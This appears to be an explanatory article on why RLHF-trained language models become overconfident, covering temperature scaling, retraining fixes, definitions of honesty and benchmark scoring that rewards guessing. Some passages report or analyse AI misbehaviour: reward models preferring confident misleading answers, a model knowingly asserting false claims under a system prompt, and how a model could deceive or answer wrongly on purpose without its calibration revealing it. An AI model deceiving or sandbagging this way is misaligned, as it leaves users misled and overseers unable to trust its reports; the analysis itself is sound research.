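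When there are more than two options, a single temperature can change how different questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives two of one question's four options 55% and 45%, with almost nothing for the others, and gives the top option of another question 60%, with the remainder split evenly over the other three. At T = 2.5 the top probabilities become 52% and 38%, so the order of the two questions flips. This can shift AUROC slightly, but rescaling adds no information about which answers are wrong, so any improvement would be luck.

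A single temperature also cannot correct errors that vary from question to question. If RLHF has sharpened a model's answer probabilities strongly in one subject and weakly in another, a temperature that corrects the first will make the model underconfident in the second. The size of this problem depends on how uneven the sharpening is, which later studies measured.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

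The best-known confirmation came from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which charts the model's calibration on part of MMLU before and after post-training. The ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074. The base and RLHF versions were equally accurate on average on multiple-choice exams, so post-training had made the model's probabilities less reliable without reducing its knowledge.

The error of 0.074 is an average over all four options, because OpenAI plotted all their probabilities instead of just the top one. If the top option's probability is too high by some amount, the other three together are too low by the same amount, and the average error over the four is half that amount. The model's chosen answers may therefore have been overconfident by around 15 percentage points. The charts show that RLHF damaged calibration, but OpenAI did not report what a temperature adjustment would have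 done.

### Temperature 2.5 on another model

In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) compared open base models from the Llama family with their chat versions on seven sets of questions. Every chat model had a higher average ECE than its base model. In the largest models, the accuracy gap between the two versions shrank or reversed, but the calibration gap remained.

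He and colleagues then tried several repairs on Llama-2-Chat 70B, with only five solved examples available per task. The simplest was to reuse the 2022 temperature of 2.5. Another fitted a temperature to whether the model got the five examples right. Their own method ignores the correct answers and picks the temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's. The figures below are averages over their results for the 57 MMLU subjects.

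| Repair | Average ECE | Subjects where ECE got worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | |
| Temperature fitted to five correct answers | 15.0% | 23 |
| T = 2.5 for everything | 11.2% | 15 |
| Temperature fitted to the base model | 9.6% | 8 |

The borrowed temperature did better than one fitted to the subject itself, even though it came from a quick experiment on a different company's model. This is partly because five answers are very few to fit to. A model that is right 60% of the time gets all five right in 8% of cases, and the fitting procedure then makes it as confident as possible. Comparing the two models' probabilities avoids this problem because each question supplies four probabilities to match instead of one right or wrong answer.

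Still, T = 2.5 was a blunt tool. It cut the ECE from 31.3% to 7.7% in professional law and from 34.4% to 14.7% in econometrics, but raised it from 7.2% to 23.5% in jurisprudence and from 6.5% to 17.8% in marketing. All 15 subjects that got worse had started with an ECE below 16%, and every subject above that level improved. In other words, it helped where the model was badly overconfident and did harm where its confidence had been mostly justified. (Some of the remaining error is noise, because many MMLU subjects have only a hundred or so questions.)

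The temperatures that He and colleagues fitted to the base model also directly test the derivation, since each one estimates $1 + a/\beta$ for a task. If the slope were the same for every task, the temperatures would all be equal. The last column shows the effect of T = 2.5 on the invented question where the base model's confidence was 60%, assuming RLHF had sharpened it by the fitted amount.

| Task | Fitted temperature | Confidence after T = 2.5 (should be 60%) |
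|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA (science facts) | 1.25 | 42% |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 1.29 | 42% |
| MMLU | 2.27 | 57% |
| LogiQA | 2.85 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA | 3.05 | 67% |

Two tasks with only two options were even further apart, with temperatures of 1.33 for judging film reviews and 3.62 for spotting toxic comments. So a temperature of 2.5 is close to right for MMLU, LogiQA and TruthfulQA. Kadavath and colleagues had used all three to test their base models, and if their RLHF tests were of the same kind, a single temperature would have worked well. On the easier tasks, 2.5 would have overcorrected badly.

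### Which part of the training does the damage

Repairing a chat model would matter less if training could avoid the damage, and He and colleagues looked for its source. They separate two things that a model can be unsure of. Format uncertainty is about how to begin the response, for example with a letter or with "Let's think step by step". Answer uncertainty is about which option is right. If $F$ is the format of response $y$, then

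$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x).$$

Suppose a base model begins its answer with a letter only 20% of the time, and chooses B in 60% of those cases. B then has a probability of 12%, which looks like extreme doubt even though the model favours B fairly strongly. He and colleagues saw roughly this in base models when the prompt contained no examples. With five solved examples in the prompt, the models began with a letter and calibration became good. Ending the prompt with an opening bracket also helped, because the bracket had already started the answer in the right format.

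Examples in the prompt changed the format that chat models used, but barely improved their calibration. He et al. concluded that the chat models' uncertainty about the answers had changed. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training. In one, confidence rose both when the model learned from example responses and during RLHF. In the other, it stayed flat while the model learned from examples, then rose sharply during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Learning from examples therefore doesn't always harm calibration.

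The cleanest evidence comes from a toy task in which a model had to pick the option containing a word named in the question. He et al. trained copies of a small Llama base model on this task in different ways, then measured their calibration on MMLU. With DPO, for example, they trained one copy on pairs of responses with the same letter in different formats, "(A)" versus "It's (A)", and another on pairs with different letters in the same format.

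Copies that had learned only the format stayed about as well calibrated as the base model. Those that had learned to prefer one letter over another became overconfident on MMLU, with DPO causing the most overconfidence. The toy task taught the models nothing about law or medicine, so practising firm choices was enough to make them too sure of unrelated answers. The copy trained by DPO on format alone improved from 70% to 96% on the toy task while keeping its calibration. He and colleagues caution that nobody knows how to separate format from answer in open-ended conversation, where preferred and rejected responses usually differ in both.

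### Rewards for sounding sure

RLHF can also reward confident wording in the responses users read. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained only on helpfulness was very well calibrated about which of two responses people would choose, but people can choose a false response over a true one.

Bai and colleagues tested their largest preference model on pairs of responses written to probe helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it scored the intended response higher in 86% of them. In all three cases where it was confidently wrong, the better response admitted ignorance, while the worse one was thorough and well written but misleading. For a question about how US presidential elections work, it scored a detailed explanation that gets the number of electors wrong much higher than a reply that admits not knowing and suggests a web search.

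There are only three cases, and people wrote these responses, whereas the preference model was trained on text written by models. Still, the failure is unsurprising given how Bai and colleagues collected their data. They told raters that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check facts, and the raters often preferred responses with broken web links. Training on such a reward encourages language models to produce responses that sound informed, whether or not they are accurate.

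Changing the temperature on the answer letters does not fix this problem, because it lies in the wording of the response. One alternative is to have the model state a probability, as Tian and colleagues did. Developers could also try to correct the reward model by adding explicit confidence scores to the comparisons and training it to favour high confidence only in the better response.

### A temperature for each token

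If the right temperature varies, a program might be able to predict it. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) added a layer to a chat model that uses the model's internal state to set a separate temperature for every token. The model's most likely answer still doesn't change, but its confidence can change by a different amount on each question, so the method could lower confidence specifically where the model is likely to be wrong.

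Xie and colleagues trained the extra layer on a general set of instructions and responses unrelated to the tests. They fitted a single temperature to the same data for comparison.

| ECE: no repair / single temperature / adaptive | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.298 / 0.270 / 0.125 | 0.221 / 0.187 / 0.069 | 0.507 / 0.492 / 0.197 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.228 / 0.175 / 0.092 | 0.150 / 0.065 / 0.061 | 0.484 / 0.443 / 0.192 |
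| Qwen-7B-Chat | 0.141 / 0.093 / 0.050 | 0.272 / 0.269 / 0.254 | 0.372 / 0.313 / 0.165 |

The single temperature nearly corrected the overconfidence in only one of the nine cases, Llama-2-13B-Chat on TriviaQA, where its Brier score was better than the adaptive method's (0.185 against 0.200). In the other eight, it left most of the overconfidence in place. T = 2.5 worked much better on Llama-2-Chat 70B, and the difference probably comes from how Xie and colleagues fitted their temperature. Most tokens in an ordinary response are connecting words and only a few carry a fact, so a temperature that suits all the tokens on average will be too low for those few. The comparison is therefore evidence against fitting one temperature to general text, but weaker evidence against choosing one for answer letters.

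The adaptive method also benefited from its loss, which pushed up the probability of the model's top token as usual when that token was right. When it was wrong, the loss pushed all tokens towards equal probability. With two more conventional losses, the adaptive method's ECE for the smaller Llama model on MMLU was 0.149 and 0.226 instead of 0.125, so the choice of loss explains part of the gain over a single temperature.

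That loss also includes a weight for wrong predictions, which largely determines how far confidence falls overall. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.6 lowered the same model's ECE on MMLU from 0.197 to 0.113. Xie and colleagues settled on 0.5 because 0.6 worsened results on TriviaQA. Someone still has to set the general level of caution by looking at test results, much as someone had to choose the temperature of 2.5.

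### Retraining the model

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the overconfidence to "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a model that matched human preferences would produce the two in a ratio of 70 to 30, but preference training tends to push the ratio well beyond that. They argue that the same thing happens on multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right. The toy experiments by He and colleagues support this, since preference training on letters alone had the same effect.

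They remedy this by fine-tuning the chat model on questions and correct answers from the subject area, using the ordinary text-prediction loss. In one version, they also train it to predict the text of the question. The fine-tuning greatly lowers confidence in wrong answers and slightly raises confidence in right ones. In their experiments, the ECE of chat models fell from 14–20% to 2–7%. The result fits Nakkiran and colleagues' theory about the text-prediction loss.

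With too much of this fine-tuning, the model becomes overconfident again as its accuracy on the training subject climbs. To counter this, Xiao and colleagues add a term to the loss. They repeatedly sort the training questions into bins by the model's confidence, compute the accuracy in each bin, and train the model's confidence towards that accuracy. If the model is right on 70% of the questions in its 90–100% bin, training lowers its confidence on those questions towards 70%.

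Xiao and colleagues explain the need for this term by dividing models into two regimes, separated by the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model can have. A model below that accuracy is "calibratable", meaning that it can reach perfect calibration without losing accuracy. A model above it can reach perfect calibration only by losing accuracy. They find that chat models typically start in the calibratable regime, so repairing their calibration need not reduce their accuracy.

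The boundary describes what today's training achieves and isn't a mathematical limit. A model that could represent any set of probabilities could be right every time with 100% confidence. It would then be perfectly accurate and perfectly calibrated, so nothing would be above the boundary. Xiao and colleagues accept that the reference point depends on the current state of language models.

Retraining can do things that no temperature can, such as changing which option the model ranks first and lowering confidence on some questions but not others. But it takes more compute and needs correct answers to questions on the same subject. The method of He and colleagues needs no correct answers, but it does need the base model, which developers of chat models often don't release. A fixed temperature such as 2.5 needs neither, which is its main remaining advantage.

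## Why calibration was treated as part of honesty

Both 2022 groups studied calibration as a matter of honesty, although dividing a model's scores by a temperature can restore its calibration without changing the text users read. Kadavath and colleagues argue that an honest system has to convey how sure it is of what it says, which requires it to tell what it knows from what it doesn't. This ability is necessary for honesty but not sufficient. Calibration on questions with known answers was an easy first test of it.

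### Definitions of honesty

Anthropic had already made calibration part of its definition of honesty in December 2021. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) described an aligned AI system as helpful, honest and harmless. Under its definition, an honest assistant gives accurate information, is calibrated and expresses uncertainty without misleading people. It is also honest about its own abilities and knowledge, and about its internal state as far as it has that information.

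Askell and colleagues add that imitating a humble and honest expert is not enough. They were worried about their own simplest method, a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations that showed the model how a good assistant talks. A model that copies such an assistant might imply that it can book a flight when it can't. Similarly, an expert's "I'm not sure" reflects gaps in the expert's knowledge, which differ from the gaps in the model's.

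In their appendix, Askell and colleagues say that an honest speaker should state only true claims and should not cause false beliefs in the listener. The second condition matters for confidence expressed in words, because a reader can take "very likely" to mean a different frequency from the one it is based on. Where the conditions conflict, they would choose whichever kind of honesty is most helpful and least harmful.

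Lin and colleagues call a model honest if it can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally, and never misrepresents any of it. They value this for safety, because people could then learn from the model that it has false information or a harmful aim, and act on the warning. On this definition, an accurate statement of confidence is one of many reports an honest model could give.

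Kadavath and colleagues use "honesty" as an umbrella term for five overlapping ideas:

- Truthfulness: does the system give accurate information, including when it finds and uses sources?
- Calibration: do its probabilities match frequencies?
- Self-knowledge: does it know what it knows, and can it predict its own behaviour and reasoning?
- Explainability: does it reveal its "thinking" completely and faithfully?
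- Non-deceptiveness: can developers keep it from learning to lie, for example because human raters reward pleasant misconceptions?

They don't offer this as a precise taxonomy, and their experiments cover only aspects of the first three.

The definitions differ on sincere mistakes. If a model internally represents the number of human chromosomes as 23 and says so, it is honest by Lin and colleagues' definition but fails the other two groups' requirement of accuracy. Calibration falls between these views because it allows some wrong answers but requires the model's confidence to reflect how often it is wrong.

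Kadavath and colleagues also argue that a model must know something about what it knows if it gives calibrated answers to questions such as "do you know the answer to X?". But a model can also be calibrated by giving every question the same confidence, which requires no self-knowledge. The argument therefore also depends on discrimination, so the AUROC results matter to it as much as the calibration charts.

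### Why human feedback looked unsuited to the job

By 2022, RLHF was the obvious way to train an assistant, and Bai and colleagues had used it for helpfulness and harmlessness. They left honesty mostly aside because they thought other techniques might train it more effectively. In three examples, their preference model mistakenly scored a polished but misleading answer far above an admission of ignorance, which shows one reason RLHF might be less effective for honesty.

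The preference model scored 86% on these test pairs, well above the average human score of 75% that another team had reported. In the worst of the three cases, the misleading answer about US presidential elections begins with the claim that it comes from a web search of a government site. It then gives 270 as the total number of electors and 250 as the number needed to win. The real figures are 538 and 270, so the familiar 270 is in the wrong place. A rater who didn't look it up could easily miss the mistake, and a better preference model would only predict that rater's choice more accurately.

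RLHF raised the larger models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of one part of honesty, probably because Bai and colleagues had told raters to choose responses that were both helpful and honest. The gains grew with model size, but they closed slightly less than half of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot performance, and the researchers wrote that they did not expect RLHF to be the best approach to honesty. Kadavath and colleagues then found that the same kind of training damaged calibration, another part of honesty.

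Askell and colleagues had suggested that honesty is more objective than helpfulness or harmlessness, so developers might train some of it without human judgement, by checking factual claims and the model's claims about itself. P(IK) is trained this way, with labels that depend on an answer key rather than on anyone's preferences.

### Honesty as a test of generalization

Kadavath and colleagues also studied self-knowledge to learn how honesty generalizes from easy questions to hard ones, because they worried about how AI systems would behave in unfamiliar situations or with information that people lack. Lin and colleagues similarly mention economic forecasts and open problems in science, where nobody yet knows the answers.

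People can reward honest reports only where they can check them. For questions beyond human knowledge, developers have to hope that the honesty a model learned on checkable questions carries over. Self-knowledge is a convenient way to study this because "do you know the answer?" means the same thing in every subject. Researchers can train a model on trivia, then test whether its reports are still accurate on arithmetic, where it got no feedback. In 2022, models often still gave higher confidence to the questions they could answer than to those they couldn't, but their calibration was worse on the new subjects.

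These tests only approximate the case that worried the researchers, in which people cannot check a model's answers. The researchers knew the answer to every test question, and the questions were hard for the model rather than for people. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that they used only five datasets with open-ended answers and that their evidence on generalization was limited. The August 2026 experiment came closer, because a model forecast its chances of solving open conjectures, whose solutions nobody knew in advance. Its forecasts were far too high. Even that experiment relied on checking the proofs afterwards, and no test that does so can show how a model reports its confidence when checking is impossible.

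### Calibration without honesty

Lin and colleagues raise the objection that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. They reply that GPT-3's abilities are too unlike a human's for this to work. GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than they are at questions such as 2 × 3 × 7. If a person would be 98% sure of the product and GPT-3 gets such questions right 40% of the time, copying the person's confidence would make GPT-3 overconfident by 58 percentage points. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model with good calibration on diverse questions is unlikely to be misrepresenting its confidence.

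The reply addresses the concern about copying people, but a model could also learn from its training labels which types of question it tends to get wrong. GPT-3's labels were based on its success rate for each type of question, so even an easy question got the rate for its whole type. If GPT-3 internally represented the answer to an easy question as certain, a stated confidence of 20% could be calibrated across the type and still misreport its internal state. A model can therefore be well calibrated and still be dishonest in the sense that Lin and colleagues define. Ruling this out requires evidence about what the model internally represents, and the evidence on introspection is limited.

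Deception is even harder to detect by measuring calibration, because calibration is an average over many answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 10,000 answers, 2,000 of them with 99% confidence. If it now lies in 20 of those 2,000, accuracy in that group falls by 1 percentage point and the overall ECE rises to 0.002, which is far too small to notice. A model could also give wrong answers on purpose and report low confidence in them, which would leave its calibration intact. Kadavath and colleagues say their work does not address deception, and that a model that had learned to deceive would not follow the simple trends they found.

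A model can also know that a claim is false and state it anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes a mild form of this. When a system prompt (the instructions a business gives the model before a conversation) asked for false claims that would do little harm, Mythos 5.1 asserted them more often than its predecessor had. Better self-knowledge would not have prevented this, since the model already knew the claims were false.

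### What people say and what is true

Base models learn to predict human writing, and Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say". They say P(True) concerns whether an answer is correct according to accepted truth, meaning according to humans. Answer keys have the same limitation. If experts are wrong about 10 of 100 questions, a model that gives their answers with 100% confidence will look perfectly calibrated against a key they wrote, although only 90% of its answers are true. A model that gave the true answers would lose marks on those 10 questions.

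Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that a base model's calibration can even require it to state falsehoods. They use the model to classify responses, counting a response as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of plausible false responses. They apply this classifier to a mixture of half valid responses, drawn from the training distribution, and half random false ones. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share it misclassifies and $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid responses, the model's own rate of false output satisfies

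$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to responses above the threshold and how often those responses occur in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ should be small after ordinary training, using an argument like the one behind Nakkiran and colleagues' theorem.

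Take questions about the birthdays of people the model has never come across, and suppose that human text always answers such questions with the right date. Each question has 364 false dates and two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know". Nothing marks out the true date, so the classifier does no better than chance and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is about 1/2. The bound becomes

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 1 - \tfrac{2}{364} - \delta \;\approx\; 0.995 - \delta.$$

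A calibrated model will get almost every date wrong. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is 1, because it puts all its probability on a response that never appears in the text. For a realistic mixture of familiar and obscure people, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

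"I don't know" is the honest reply when asked for a stranger's birthday, but it makes the model miscalibrated in this sense because $\delta$ compares the model's output with human text. Honesty instead requires the model's confidence in a claim to match the chance that the claim is true. A base model can be calibrated in both ways at once when it names a date and gives that date a probability of 1/365. To become honest, it has to stop stating the date as fact. A base model's calibration therefore shows that it contains useful information, but further training has to change how the model writes to make use of it.

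### Uncertainty that readers never see

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish three signals of confidence: token probabilities, the confidence the model states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. One can be well calibrated while another is not. Most users of chat models see only the behaviour, because they don't ask for a number.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how well unprompted hedging predicts errors. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2% of the time. Hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. A reader who rejected every hedged answer would still accept about three-quarters of the wrong answers and would lose about a ninth of the right ones.

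Some questions in the study left out information the models needed, such as which person or thing the question was about. The models could ask for it, and sometimes did. When they answered instead, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, but they stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information in only 27 of 471 answers. They hedged wrong answers to these questions about as often as wrong answers to complete questions.

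These figures alone don't show whether the models failed to detect their uncertainty or detected it and didn't express it. But signals that researchers extract from models have often separated right answers from wrong ones much better than this, with AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.9 on other models and questions. At least part of the problem is probably that models don't express uncertainty they could detect. If so, the 2022 experiments tested an ability that honesty requires, but training has not yet connected that ability to what models write.

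### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame much of this on how developers test models. An ordinary benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". In an informal trial, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, might score such an admission below a fair answer that contained invented details.

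Adding a few special tests for false claims won't help much, they argue, as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing. They want the main benchmarks to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

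which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is then worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that would put the break-even point at 67%.)

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 96% chance of being right on each of 50 questions, 60% on each of another 30, and 10% on each of the remaining 20. If it answers all of them, it will get 68 right and 32 wrong on average.

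| Threshold in the instructions | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if the model always answers | Score if it answers only above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary marking) | 0 | 68 | 68 |
| 50% | 1 | 36 | 52 |
| 75% | 3 | −28 | 42 |
| 90% | 9 | −220 | 30 |

Under ordinary marking, the model would lose 2 points by declining the 20 questions it can hardly answer. With a threshold, it gains points by declining them, and it gains more as the penalty for wrong answers rises.

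Kalai and colleagues call the ideal behaviour "behavioral calibration": at every threshold, the model answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and otherwise says that it doesn't know. The model never has to state a number. Even so, testing this at every threshold demands the same information as a stated probability. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence $q$ is above $t$, and let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Multiplying each score by $1-t$ and averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

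$$\int_0^q \bigl[c(1-t) - (1-c)\,t\bigr]\,dt = cq - \tfrac{1}{2}q^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[c - (q-c)^2\bigr].$$

This is half the reward that Damani and colleagues used to train a model to state accurate confidence. Any single threshold is much less demanding, since it tests only whether the model can tell if its chance of being right is above or below that threshold.

The proposal requires a stated threshold because the right level of caution depends on how serious a mistake would be. Without one, no model that makes mistakes could be best for every purpose. Kalai and colleagues accept that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, because a model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question.

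### Developers' rules and measurements

Developers have since written calibration into the rules for their models. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked five outcomes from a confident right answer down to a confident wrong one. The table gives the score for each outcome under three marking schemes, with "confident" taken to mean 95% and "hedged" 60%.

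| Outcome, best to worst | Ordinary marking | Threshold of 50% | Correctness and Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Hedged right answer | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | 0 | −1 | −0.36 |
| Confident wrong answer | 0 | −1 | −0.90 |

Ordinary marking gives the three worst outcomes the same score. The threshold scheme distinguishes not answering from answering wrongly, but it ignores hedging. Only the last scheme reproduces OpenAI's full ranking.

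Anthropic's measurements resemble the middle column. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes three tests of factual knowledge that the models took without web search. Graders marked each response as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and the main result was the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%, although a model can follow it deliberately only if its instructions mention the penalty. On 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult questions written by people, Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6.

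A net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, still mixes knowledge with honesty. A model with 60 right answers, 30 wrong and 10 abstentions scores 30, and so does one with 40 right, 10 wrong and 50 abstentions. When the first model didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 75% of the time, compared with 17% for the second. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, reports the two qualities separately. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but only 15th on the measure of how often a model declines or admits ignorance instead of answering wrongly. It still topped the combined index, so that ranking alone didn't reveal the weakness. The separate measure is also flawed, because a model that always said "I don't know" would score perfectly on it.

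In the system card of September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the additional answers raise the score if more than half of them are right, but with a penalty of 9 points, more than 90% of them must be right.

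Counting abstentions shows whether a model abstains when it should, but not whether it is calibrated when it answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for calibration measurements in the reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none, although GPT-4's report had included them in 2023. The researchers describe their review as an illustration, and they may have missed isolated cases. They propose reporting a calibration score with every benchmark result, which would need only a confidence level and a grade for each answer, and they want reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw in the method.
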